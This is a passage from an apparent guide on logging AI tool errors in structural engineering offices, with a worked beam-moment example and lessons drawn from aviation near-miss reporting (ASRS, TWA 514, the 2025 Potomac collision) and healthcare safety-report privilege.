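The tests provide good evidence for misread drawings, changes not carried through and variation between runs, but none has a separate count of unit errors. They are on the list because the Institution of Structural Engineers names misapplied units as a weakness of language models, and a mix-up between kips and kilonewtons is large enough to cause a collapse.

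An error can belong to more than one type. For example, a chatbot that recommends removing the wall may also have misread the drawing. Almost everything a language model writes sounds confident, so the label for confident recommendations is useful only for advice someone might act on directly. The list leaves out the kind of AI involved because, as Sidhu and colleagues warn, categories based on technology go out of date. A wrong support condition will still be the same type of error when engineers use different tools.

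### A threshold for recording

A firm could begin with errors in engineering content, meaning any load, dimension, material, calculation or instruction that someone else will rely on. It would record such an error if at least one of these is true:

- the result would have been unsafe if someone had built it;
- the error passed at least one design check;
- the same error has happened before.

The first condition catches the errors most likely to hurt people, however early someone noticed them. "Unsafe" should mean that the finished part would not have met the code's requirements for strength, stability or fire resistance. Requiring that it would have collapsed would set the bar too high, because safety margins keep many under-designed beams standing. The drawback is that the engineer has to judge a design that was never built, and someone who has just fixed a problem tends to think it was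 never serious. An engineer who is still unsure after a few minutes' thought should record the error.

An error that passed a design check reveals a weakness in the checking as well as in the tool. It is also more likely to be subtle, as most errors that escape checking are. Such an error meets the condition for recording even if the result was safe, because luck often determines whether an error is on the safe side. A chatbot that picks the wrong terrain category may overestimate the wind load on one project and underestimate it on the next. The condition works only if the firm defines a check strictly enough to exclude approval by a second chatbot.

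A harmless error that appears once may be chance, but a second one from the same tool on the same kind of task suggests a cause that somebody could remove. Engineers can recognise the repeat only if someone noted the first error. A shared list with one line per harmless error is enough, and engineers write a full record when a similar error appears again. To judge similarity, they should compare the type of error and the task, since the wording of the AI's answers will probably differ.

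Once a failure has a record, each repeat needs only a date and a note of anything new. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants for much the same reason, because editors could not investigate every repeat of a known failure from scratch. A design office therefore keeps one record for each failure, with a running total of occurrences.

Nobody has tested this threshold in a design office, so a firm should try it for a month or two and count the records it produces. If there are too many to read, the firm could wait for a third occurrence before writing up a harmless error, but it should not change the condition on unsafe results.

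### Four cases

A chatbot gives an engineer the formula for a beam held in place by a floor, and the engineer notices at once that this beam has no floor holding it. The error did not get past any check and wasted only two minutes, but the engineer records it as an omitted failure mode because the result would have been unsafe.

Suppose an AI tool classes a sheltered suburban site as open coast. The wind load is too high, the frame comes out heavier than necessary, and the checker approves it. The fabricator then asks why a small office needs such large columns. The building would have been safe, but the error belongs in the database because the wrong load got past a design check. Someone should also find out whether the tool ever classes exposed sites as sheltered, which would make the wind load too low.

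Suppose a chatbot quotes a bolt spacing rule from a superseded edition of a design code. The engineer looks it up, finds the same rule in the new edition and corrects the reference. This error needs only a line on the shared list. Two weeks later, the same chatbot gives a colleague an outdated reference for welds, and again the rule has not changed. The second error justifies a full record, because the next outdated rule may be one that did change.

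An AI-drafted site report calls the main beam the "principle beam", and the engineer corrects the spelling before sending the report. The tool may well repeat the error, and a checker may miss it, but it stays out of the database because it won't change what anyone calculates or builds.

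## Writing the record in a design office

Suppose a floor beam spans 8 m between two steel columns and carries a design load of 20 kN per metre. The beam is simply supported, meaning the connections hold up its ends but leave them free to rotate. An engineer asks a chatbot for the largest bending moment, a measure of the bending effect the beam must resist, and gets 107 kilonewton-metres (kNm). A reviewer works it out by hand and gets 160 kNm.

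For a load w per metre and a span L, the largest moment in a simply supported beam is wL²/8, which is 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm. The chatbot used wL²/12, the moment at the ends of a beam whose ends can't rotate, and got 20 × 8² / 12 = 107 kNm, which is a third too low. Because wL²/12 is a textbook formula and 107 kNm is plausible for this beam, a reviewer skimming the calculation could easily have missed the mistake. The mistake needs a record because a beam sized for 107 kNm would be unsafe.

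### From the error to a closed record

The reviewer first makes sure nobody uses the wrong number by correcting the live calculation, after saving a copy of the faulty one, and telling anyone who already has it, such as the technician drawing the beam. The reviewer also has to check what else the wrong assumption affected. The force on each end connection is still right, because it is 80 kN whether or not the ends can rotate. The deflection, or sag, is probably wrong, because a beam with fixed ends sags only a fifth as much as a simply supported one under the same load. If the chatbot calculated the deflection too, the beam may look five times stiffer than it is.

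The next job is to look for the same error in other live projects. This should come before any paperwork, because a fabricator may be about to cut steel. The reviewer asks the author where the prompt came from. If it came from an office template, everyone who used the template may have the same wrong moment. If the chatbot wrote a script, somebody has to find every copy of it. The projects closest to construction should be checked first. If a beam with the error is already in place, the engineer responsible for that building needs to know the same day.

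A list of the firm's AI tools, with the date it first used each one, makes this search much quicker. If the firm first used the chatbot in February, nobody needs to search the projects it finished in January. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the rules that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has applied to its members since March 2026. Regulated firms must keep a written register of every AI system that materially affects their services, with its purpose, the date they first used it and the date of the next review. The rules don't cover engineers, but the register is worth copying.

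The author and the reviewer then save the evidence and fill in the record, preferably on the same day and together, because the reviewer knows what is wrong with the answer and the author has the chatbot conversation. The reviewer may not know that AI was involved unless the author marked the calculation.

A second engineer, who neither wrote nor reviewed the calculation, classifies the error. This engineer confirms that it was an error, chooses the type (here, a wrong support condition), judges how serious it was and looks for an existing record of the same failure. People who classify their own errors may use the same label for different things, and they are not the best judges of how serious those errors were. For a sole practitioner, the best substitute is to ask a friend at another practice, with the project details removed. Coming back to the record a week later is better than nothing.

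The record stays open until someone has taken an action that makes the error less likely. Reminding staff to check AI output hardly counts, because they already knew to do that. For the beam, a better action is to add a compulsory line for the end supports to the office template, then run the new template several times to see whether the error recurs. The action needs a deadline and one named person responsible for it. *Building an AI-ready architecture firm*, a toolkit from the American Institute of Architects, warns that AI governance fails when it is everyone's job, because no one then takes responsibility for it. The person named in the record, or someone more senior, also needs the authority to stop staff from using a tool while the firm investigates.

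### Saving the evidence and repeating the task

The prompt and the model version are the easiest things to lose. The vendor may change the model without notice, and some firms automatically delete chat histories after a fixed period. The Construction Index's *Building confidence in AI* adds that vendors may withdraw AI features that now come free with other software, or start charging for them. The engineer is also about to correct the source files. People soon forget the exact wording of a prompt, and a summary such as "I asked it for the moment in a beam" leaves out the detail that might explain the error.

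For the beam, the author should save the whole conversation as text, the drawing that went with it (including its revision number), the date and time, and the model name and settings shown on the screen. A screenshot is a useful extra, but it is hard to search or paste back into the tool. If the software doesn't display the model name, the product version and exact time may let the vendor identify it later. If the chatbot draws on the firm's own library, its answers also depend on what the library contained at the time. The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends version control for such datasets so that a firm can return to a working version after bad data gets in. Version control also lets an engineer see which documents the chatbot had on the day of the error.

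The author can then run the task again in a new conversation. The old one contains the wrong answer and perhaps the reviewer's correction, and either could influence the next reply. If the tool carries information over from earlier conversations, the author should turn that feature off. The prompt, files and settings should otherwise stay the same.

One rerun is not enough. If the error occurs in 20% of runs, three reruns will all give the right answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Ten reruns will all be right only about 11% of the time, so ten is a reasonable number for a short task. Even ten right answers in a row don't rule out an error rate of one in four. The record should therefore include the count, such as "wrong in 6 of 10", and the date. If the error never recurs, the record is still valid, because the first answer was wrong and could have reached the drawings.

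Reruns can also test a suspected cause. Suppose the original prompt described the beam as "connected to columns at both ends", and the chatbot gets it wrong in 6 of 10 runs. The author adds the words "simply supported", changes nothing else, and gets ten right answers in ten more runs. If the new words made no difference, the chance of all six errors falling in the first ten runs would be about 1 in 185. This is good evidence that the missing words mattered, at least for this model in this week. The author should do both sets of runs on the same day, in case the model changes.

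Every rerun sends the prompt to the tool again. The Institution of Structural Engineers distinguishes web-based language models, models integrated into design software or office platforms, and siloed models, which run entirely within the firm's own systems. It advises engineers not to give confidential project information to web-based models, and says that even integrated tools may process data on outside servers. The beam question needs only the span, load and support conditions, so the author can leave out the client and the address. Removing details from a longer prompt may change the answer, so the author should note what was removed.

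### The completed record

The finished record for the beam fits on one page. The details of the prompt and the earlier check are invented.

| Field | Entry for the beam | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Largest moment in a floor beam, to choose its size | Staff can search for similar work |
| Tool and model version | Office chatbot; name, version and time copied from the screen | A fault may affect one version or many |
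| Prompt and source files | Full conversation; framing plan, revision C | Others can repeat the task and see what was missing |
| Output | 107 kNm, from wL²/12 | The exact mistake is easier to recognise next time |
| Correct answer and how the reviewer established it | 160 kNm, from wL²/8; confirmed from the support forces | A reader can confirm that it was an error |
| Step at which someone caught it | Hand calculation during the design check | The firm can see how close the error came to site |
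| Checks it had passed | The author's own read-through | A check that missed the error may need to change |
| Consequence if built | Moment 50% above the beam's resistance at full design load | The firm can deal with dangerous errors first |
| Probable cause | Prompt did not say that the ends could rotate | The action should address the cause |

The correct answer needs a check that doesn't rely on a chatbot, ideally by a second method. The beam carries 20 kN/m over 8 m, or 160 kN in total, so each support pushes up with 80 kN. At mid-span, the left support produces a moment of 80 × 4 = 320 kNm. The 80 kN of load on the left half acts on average 2 m from mid-span and subtracts 160 kNm, leaving 160 kNm. This takes a minute and doesn't depend on anyone remembering the right formula. For an error about a code clause, the check is the clause itself, cited with its edition and page.

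"Passed the design check" can mean several things, so the record should state the level of check. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* has four. In a process check, the checker confirms that the designer did all the required analysis and calculations. Spot checks cover key elements whose failure could endanger life or cause a critical structural failure. A basic check looks for ways the structure could suffer catastrophic collapse or significant damage, and in a full detailed check the engineer examines every element. An error that survives a full detailed check is far more worrying than one that survives a process check. For spot checks, the record should also say whether the checker looked at this beam, because a check that didn't include it had no chance of catching the error.

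The entry for the consequence takes a little arithmetic. The full design load would produce a moment of 160 kNm in the beam, which is 50% too much if its resistance is exactly 107 kNm. The design load includes safety factors. If those average 1.4, the heaviest load the engineer expects is about 14.3 kN/m, which would produce a moment of 114 kNm, so the beam would have no margin even in ordinary use. However, beams come in standard sizes, and a separate limit on deflection often forces the engineer to choose a larger one, so the finished floor might have been adequate by luck. The record can mention that, but it should describe the danger first.

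"AI hallucination" is a poor entry for the probable cause because nobody can act on it. The person who prepared the beam calculation left something out of the prompt, and the office template had no place for it. A firm can change both. Errors of this kind are much older than chatbots. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes a review by the Institution of Structural Engineers of more than 900 reports to CROSS, the confidential scheme for structural safety, which found that 43% involved digital processes. Calculation errors made up 22% of all reports, often with inconsistent calculations and assumptions behind them. Modelling errors, including those in building models, accounted for 13%, and misused monitoring methods for 8%.

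A firm could use the same form for errors that don't involve AI, with a box to tick when AI played a part. AIA recommends comparing error rates in AI-assisted and traditional work, which a firm can't do if it records only the AI errors. It might conclude that the chatbot is especially prone to mistakes about supports when its own graduate engineers make them just as often.

### Reporting routes and verification records

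Guidance from the Institution of Structural Engineers says that firms need a reporting route but leaves the details to them. It calls for staff to have a visible point of contact, which in a small firm may be a single AI lead. The Institution's *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* tells firms to document and track issues and to act promptly on safety concerns. Neither document lists the fields a report should contain.

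Both documents favour an anonymous option. That is sensible for a serious concern about a tool or a manager, but it works badly for the beam, because the second engineer can't ask the author for the missing drawing or ask what they meant by "connected". In an office of ten people, colleagues could probably identify the author from the prompt anyway. A confidential report, in which only the AI lead knows who wrote it, keeps most of the protection and still allows questions. Firms could make named reports the normal route and keep confidential and anonymous reports for people who would otherwise say nothing.

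The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), written for American architects, describes a different document, the verification record. A firm keeps this record for important AI-assisted work whether or not anyone finds a mistake. As the work proceeds, staff record what the AI contributed, how it was tested and against which source, who verified it, and the result. The article's example is a study of building regulations in a set of sealed permit drawings, in which a language model has blended the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cited a fire-resistance rule that does not exist in the local edition. Under deadline pressure, everyone accepts the study because nobody is assigned to trace the citation to the code.

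The two kinds of record fit together well. If the test fails, the five items in the verification record already cover much of the error record, including the task, the output and the correct answer. The verification records also supply the missing denominator: 12 errors in 300 verified outputs give a rate of 4%. (Whether either document could be used against the firm in court is a separate problem.)

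These records could easily become too much paperwork. People who spoke to the ACEC Research Institute generally wanted engineers to record their engineering judgment, including which assumptions they accepted or rejected, rather than every exchange with an AI tool. AIA suggests no project record for low-risk uses such as meeting notes, a note for significant medium-risk uses such as code summaries, and documentation for every high-risk use, such as life-safety analysis. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026) also divides uses into three levels of risk. It calls for formal verification, independent review and a clear trail back to the source data and assumptions for anything that influences a design decision. The beam calculation belongs in the top level, even though it takes only one line.

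The surveyors' standard is stricter. For each AI output that materially affects a service, a named surveyor must accept responsibility for a written decision on whether it is reliable enough to use. The decision must cover the assumptions, any concerns and the reasons for them, and what could reduce those concerns. Doing this for every beam would be impractical, and Pullinger and Rowlands accept random samples where firms produce outputs in large numbers. But writing down the assumptions might have exposed the error in the beam before review, because the author would have had to state the chatbot's assumptions about the supports.

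### Signs that a log is failing

An internal log can appear to work long after it has stopped being useful. The number of reports is a poor measure of its usefulness, because it falls both when staff make fewer errors and when they stop reporting them. The content of the records is usually more informative.

If the form is too long, staff put it off and submit records in batches at the end of the month. The gap between the error and the report grows from a day to several weeks, and by then the prompt has often been lost. Staff complete the fields near the top, write "n/a" or "see above" in the later ones, and choose suspiciously often from the top of each menu. A firm can count how often staff leave each field blank and remove the fields that nobody uses. It should be more reluctant to remove the prompt and model version, which are tedious to record but impossible to reconstruct. Moving those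 two fields to the top of the form may work better.

Blame affects reporting differently. People still report harmless errors, but they report few dangerous ones and almost none that passed a design check, because those embarrass two people. They nearly always record the AI as the probable cause, and hardly ever a vague prompt or a rushed review. Reports may also drop sharply in one team after a manager criticises somebody. ICE's *CROSS-UK* quotes Judith Hackitt, who reviewed British building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire, on the value of no-blame reporting in sectors such as airlines. If a manager promises no blame and then brings up a record at someone's annual appraisal, staff will quickly stop trusting the promise.

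AI errors may be slightly easier to talk about than human ones. In a Dublin City University case study included by Cortis and colleagues, students criticised AI-generated writing more honestly than anonymised work by other students. This is weak evidence, because the students were a mixed group of undergraduates in 2024 and none were engineers. It also covers only the AI's part in a near-miss. An engineer may be happy to report that the chatbot used the wrong formula but much less willing to report having signed the calculation.

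When reporters hear nothing back, many of them report once and never again. The firm can measure this by counting how many people who filed a first report filed a second within, say, six months. Open records pile up, and the same error recurs because nobody changed the template. Closed records can also be misleading if the action on most of them is "noted" or "staff reminded". Telling the reporter within a week what the second engineer decided takes almost no effort. The ACEC Research Institute recommends sharing lessons across project teams, which also shows people that somebody reads their reports.

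Sometimes only the junior staff report. The records then cover the tasks that graduates do, such as designing single beams and looking up code references, but not the choice of structural system or the review of a complicated model. A careless reader would conclude that graduates cause most of the AI errors. The firm should compare the names in the log with the list of people who have AI accounts. If partners hold a third of the accounts and file none of the reports, they are probably leaving incidents unreported. AIA recommends monthly "Show Your Failures" sessions in which leaders go first. It offers no data on whether they work, but a partner who describes an embarrassing mistake of their own does show that senior staff make them too.

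None of these signs proves that people are hiding errors, so the firm also needs a check that doesn't depend on reports. It can adapt the surveyors' random samples. Every three months, someone picks 40 AI-assisted calculations at random, reads the reviewers' marks and earlier versions, and counts the corrections that should have led to a record. If there are ten and the log contains six of them, the log is capturing about 60% of the errors that people catch.

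Suppose the firm received 12 reports last quarter and only 4 this quarter. If 60% of recordable errors reached the log last quarter, there were about 20 errors (12 / 0.6). If the new sample shows that only 20% reached it this quarter, there were again about 20 (4 / 0.2). Both estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they show that the drop in reports is not good evidence of fewer errors. The person who reads the sample should also recheck some of the calculations from scratch, because old correction marks show only the errors that a reviewer caught.

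## How aviation collects and uses near-miss reports

Other firms can't learn from AI errors that a firm records only in its own log. US airlines had the same problem in 1974, when an accident exposed it. That accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has since collected more than two million reports.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was diverting to Dulles airport, west of Washington, because its intended airport was not accepting landings. The controller cleared the Boeing 727 for an approach to runway 12 while it was still 44 miles out and descending through cloud. The captain read the approach chart and told the first officer that 1,800 feet was "the bottom". The aircraft descended to about that height and hit Mount Weather, 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

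The minimum of 1,800 feet applied only to the later part of the approach. Before a point called Round Hill, the minimum was 3,400 feet, a figure that appeared on the chart's map but not on its side view of the descent. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 727-231*, the captain noticed the 3,400 feet on the way down. The crew decided that it didn't apply because the controller had already cleared them for the approach. They assumed that a controller with radar would have given them an altitude limit if there had been high ground ahead, while the controller assumed that avoiding high ground was the crew's job.

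Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew realised how low they had been only when they reviewed the chart afterwards, and they reported it through a new company scheme that accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish anyone.

The warning then stayed almost entirely inside the airline. According to a 1975 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, the airline contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and watch the flights on radar when they had time. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. The airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to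 the FAA and sent a reminder about altitudes to its own crews, but TWA's pilots did not get one.

The test with the chart was weak evidence because pilots reading a chart on the ground, probably aware that someone has just misread it, are unlikely to repeat a mistake that a busy crew makes while flying in cloud.

The FAA also had older warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote in July 1970 that the confusion could be disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings, but cancelled it less than six months later. The NTSB found that the FAA contributed to the crash by failing to resolve a problem it had known about for years. A national reporting scheme could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have forced the FAA to change the procedure.

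### Why NASA runs the scheme

At the time of the accident, pilots and controllers had no formal way to tell the FAA about an unsafe flight procedure around an airport. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet because they feared punishment. The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, so a pilot who reported flying too low risked being grounded.

In May 1975 the FAA started its own programme for collecting reports. It then asked NASA to act as a third party. Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, quotes the FAA's explanation that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program". NASA does aviation research but has no power over anyone's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for it and protects the people who report, and NASA still receives the reports and removes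 the names.

### From a report to an alert

If the United captain were reporting to ASRS today, he would fill in a form online or mail a paper one. He would put his name and address in the top portion, called the identification strip, and NASA would stamp the report with the date and time it arrived.

Two analysts screen the report within five working days, deciding how urgent it is and whether it needs a full analysis. NASA recruits experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics for this work, so at least one of the two would probably see why 1,800 feet was dangerous so far from Dulles. If the first officer has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record.

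An analyst may then call the captain to clear up details, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. For example, the analyst might ask which part of the chart the captain was reading. He had looked at the side view and missed the 3,400 feet on the map.

After the analysis, NASA sends the identification strip back to the captain and deletes his details from its records. Analysts code the report with standard categories so that people can find similar events, and someone checks the coding. NASA adds the de-identified account to a public database and destroys the original. After that, nobody can get the captain's name from NASA or ask him further questions.

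NASA classifies every report broadly, but its analysts choose which ones to code in full. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports, so each entry is one person's account of what happened. That is acceptable for a report about a confusing chart, because the confusion is itself the hazard. It would be riskier for a report about a disputed code clause, because an engineer who has misread the clause could mislead anyone who searches the database.

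If a report describes a hazard that someone should look at soon, NASA sends an alert to the organisation that can fix it. It sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for the rest, and raises some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. In 2023, NASA sent one notice about two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed that the controllers' chart didn't match the pilots' chart, and expected to have the charts corrected by October. Another notice concerned a closed area at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that its markings met the standard, but agreed to enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA can't order anyone to make changes, so both fixes depended on the recipient's cooperation.

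ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Since 1976 it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports and 36 alerts. Reports that don't lead to an alert are still useful for research, and the best of them appear in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of short accounts in the reporters' own words. NASA says it is read over 1.5 million times a year.

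NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents near-miss reporting has prevented. It credits the reports with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bars airline crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight. But other changes would have made flying safer even without the reports. After the TWA accident, the FAA required ground-proximity alarms in airliners and told controllers to include altitude limits in clearances like the one Flight 514 received.

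### What a reporter is spared

The FAA sets out the protection in an advisory circular, AC 00-46F. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it may still receive a formal finding of violation. However, the FAA will not impose a civil penalty (a fine) or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions are met:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or a case that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
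- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude on 1 March, and notices at once, therefore has until 11 March to send the report. NASA returns the identification strip so that the pilot can prove the report was sent. A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, stops the FAA from using the report itself against the pilot, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

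The waiver gives pilots only limited immunity. The finding of violation stays on record and rules out a second waiver for the next five years, though the pilot can still file reports. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an employer from disciplining the pilot or an injured passenger from suing.

There is some evidence that such promises bring in reports. The FAA offered immunity to people who reported near midair collisions for a study in 1968, and by most accounts reports rose sharply during the offer and fell after it ended. This pattern is consistent with fear having kept people quiet, though publicity for the study may also have helped. The later growth of ASRS is weaker evidence for the effect of immunity, because reporters had some protection throughout. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, but heavier air traffic and online forms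 are more likely explanations for the increase.

### Reports inside an airline

Many airlines and charter companies also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which collects reports from their own employees. The reports go to a committee that typically has one member each from the company, the FAA and the employees' union. Its members know the company's routes and training, and they can get a procedure changed without waiting for an outside body. Some ASAP reports also go electronically to NASA's scheme.

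The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* shows how difficult the totals are to interpret. The foundation's programme for its members recorded more reports (2,079) than events (1,458) in 2025 because several people can report the same event. Both totals had fallen from the year before. The foundation took this as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures were working, but it also planned to check that they weren't just tired of reporting.

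ASRS has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its intake fell by 39%, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't measure an improvement in safety. The mix of reporters can also mislead. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent in 4,695 reports and mechanics sent in 260, but this 18-fold gap doesn't measure how much more often pilots make mistakes. Pilots have a strong incentive to report, because many of their errors break a flying rule and a report can save them from a suspension.

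NASA therefore warns users of the database that the number of reports on a problem can't show how common it is. A thousand reports prove that something has happened many times, and careful statistical analysis can reveal somewhat more, but ASRS has no reliable denominator for calculating a rate.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when an Army Black Hawk helicopter flew into its path. The two aircraft collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport, and all 67 people aboard died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

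The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter that kept to the eastern bank and the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. Controllers relied on the pilots to see each other. The helicopter crew twice said that they had the jet in sight, but the cockpit recordings suggest that they didn't know a collision was coming. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

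The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the investigators' full analysis. It includes several counts of how often aircraft had come close to each other near the airport:

| What the records counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes within 1,000 feet of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
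| The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Aeroplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
| Alarms telling airline crews to climb or descend to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

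The first four rows come from automatic records, and the last comes from voluntary reports. The 85 reports average about one and a half a month, compared with 390 encounters a month in the third row. Many of those encounters were routine flights in which the pilots could see each other and kept apart, so the gap doesn't mean that pilots ignored hundreds of near-disasters. In other encounters, the pilots may not have known how close they were. Still, anyone who relied on the reports alone would have badly underestimated how often helicopters and airliners came near each other.

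ASRS did receive a warning of this danger in July 2015. The report described a near-miss between a helicopter and an aircraft circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre the regional jet was making ten years later.

The FAA had access to nearly all of this information. Its automatic system for spotting risky events produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers did not classify any of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. Homendy explains that the reviewers concentrated on whether someone had broken a rule. They would therefore find little to report when a helicopter passed close to an airliner but everyone had followed the rules. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar data to track close encounters.

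Controllers at the airport had recognized the danger without any of these databases. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, in the same area as the later accident, some of them formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation for the lack of action. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

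The Army had a different problem. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Fear doesn't explain this well, because they told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns. They didn't say why they hadn't used the forms, but research the NTSB cites on pilots elsewhere points to the effort of reporting and the belief that nothing will change, as well as fear. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

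Some people who could have helped prevent near misses never learned that they were contributing to them. A helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment can set off an airliner's alarm without the helicopter's pilot noticing. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its flights had been setting off these alarms.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route so close to a runway approach first in its probable cause, followed by the agency's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. The NTSB also named more immediate causes: the helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet, the control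 tower team was overloaded, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It listed the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

Two of the NTSB's 50 recommendations directly concern near-misses. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters, and to tell the people involved in a near-miss while it can still be investigated. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks after the accident, some twelve years after the working group first objected to it.

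### What an engineering scheme could copy

Most of ASRS's process for handling reports would suit structural engineering. An independent host could receive confidential reports, have experienced engineers read them and phone the people who submitted them, and then delete the names. CROSS has already adopted much of this approach. If 50 groups of firms each reported 190 caught errors a year, as in the earlier example, the host would receive 9,500 reports, roughly what ASRS receives in a month. A small staff should have time to process them and look for the same fault behind reports that seem unrelated.

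The protection from punishment is harder to copy. The FAA can make its promise because it licenses every civilian pilot in the United States and decides whom to penalise. Separate state boards license American engineers, and professional institutions grant British engineers chartered status. A board could agree to be more lenient with an engineer who reports an honest mistake within ten days. But no board can waive a client's right to sue, and engineers usually worry more about a negligence claim or an angry client than about a board's penalties.

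Aviation also benefits from standard operations. Every airline crew approaching runway 12 at Dulles had to follow the same procedure, so one correction to the chart could help them all. Buildings vary much more, and a report about an unusual roof may never apply to another project. Design codes, software and AI models are the closest things engineers have to a shared approach chart. A warning that a named model leaves out the strength reduction for thick packing plates could help hundreds of offices, at least until the vendor changes the model. An engineering scheme should therefore give priority to alerts about faults in shared tools.

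Radar records a close encounter between aircraft whether or not anyone reports it, but a design office has no equivalent. The best substitute is probably the random sample of checked calculations that a firm can use to test its own log. If several firms sampled their work in the same way and sent the results to the host, the host could estimate at least roughly how many errors went unreported.

An engineering host would also have no power to make anyone respond, and aviation's experience suggests that this is a serious weakness. The FAA had the authority to fix both the approach procedure at Dulles and the helicopter route in Washington, but it left them unchanged for years after the first warnings. A software vendor that receives an alert from a small engineering charity will find it even easier to do nothing. The host could at least publish each alert with the recipient's name, the date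 and any reply. If the vendor hasn't answered after a month, the host should note that in the entry so that engineers can decide whether to keep using the tool.

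## How healthcare, rail, nuclear power and chemicals share reports

A pilot who reports a mistake to ASRS can still be sued. Staff in American hospitals also had reason to fear lawsuits if they reported mistakes, so in 2005 Congress kept certain safety reports out of court. Railways, nuclear operators and chemical companies rely less on legal protection than on controlling who handles the reports and who may read them.

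### Legal privilege in healthcare

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (Patient Safety Act) protects reports that a hospital or other healthcare provider prepares for a patient safety organization (PSO). A PSO collects reports from several providers, looks for patterns and advises on preventing further harm. To get onto the federal list of PSOs, an organization can't be a health insurer, and it must make patient safety its main activity, employ licensed medical professionals and have contracts with more than one provider.

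The protection is privilege, a legal rule that stops people from demanding a document or using it in a lawsuit. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, and the hospital's safety staff work out why and send their analysis to a PSO. Under *§ 299b–22* of the U.S. Code, the patient's lawyer can't obtain the analysis, a civil court can't admit it as evidence, and the state nursing board can't use it in a disciplinary hearing. The hospital can't fire the nurse or deny them a promotion for reporting the error in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals an identifiable report faces a penalty, which the Act set at up to $10,000 per violation.

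The privilege doesn't cover the event itself, so the patient's lawyer can still read the medical record and question the nurse under oath. A hospital can't protect an existing document by sending the PSO a copy, because the Act excludes anything the hospital collects or keeps separately. The PSO may publish a lesson from the case if nobody could identify the people or the hospital from it. The original analysis remains privileged even though the published version isn't.

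Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. This suggests that fear of litigation discouraged reporting, though people don't always do what they say they would in a survey.

### Where courts have limited the privilege

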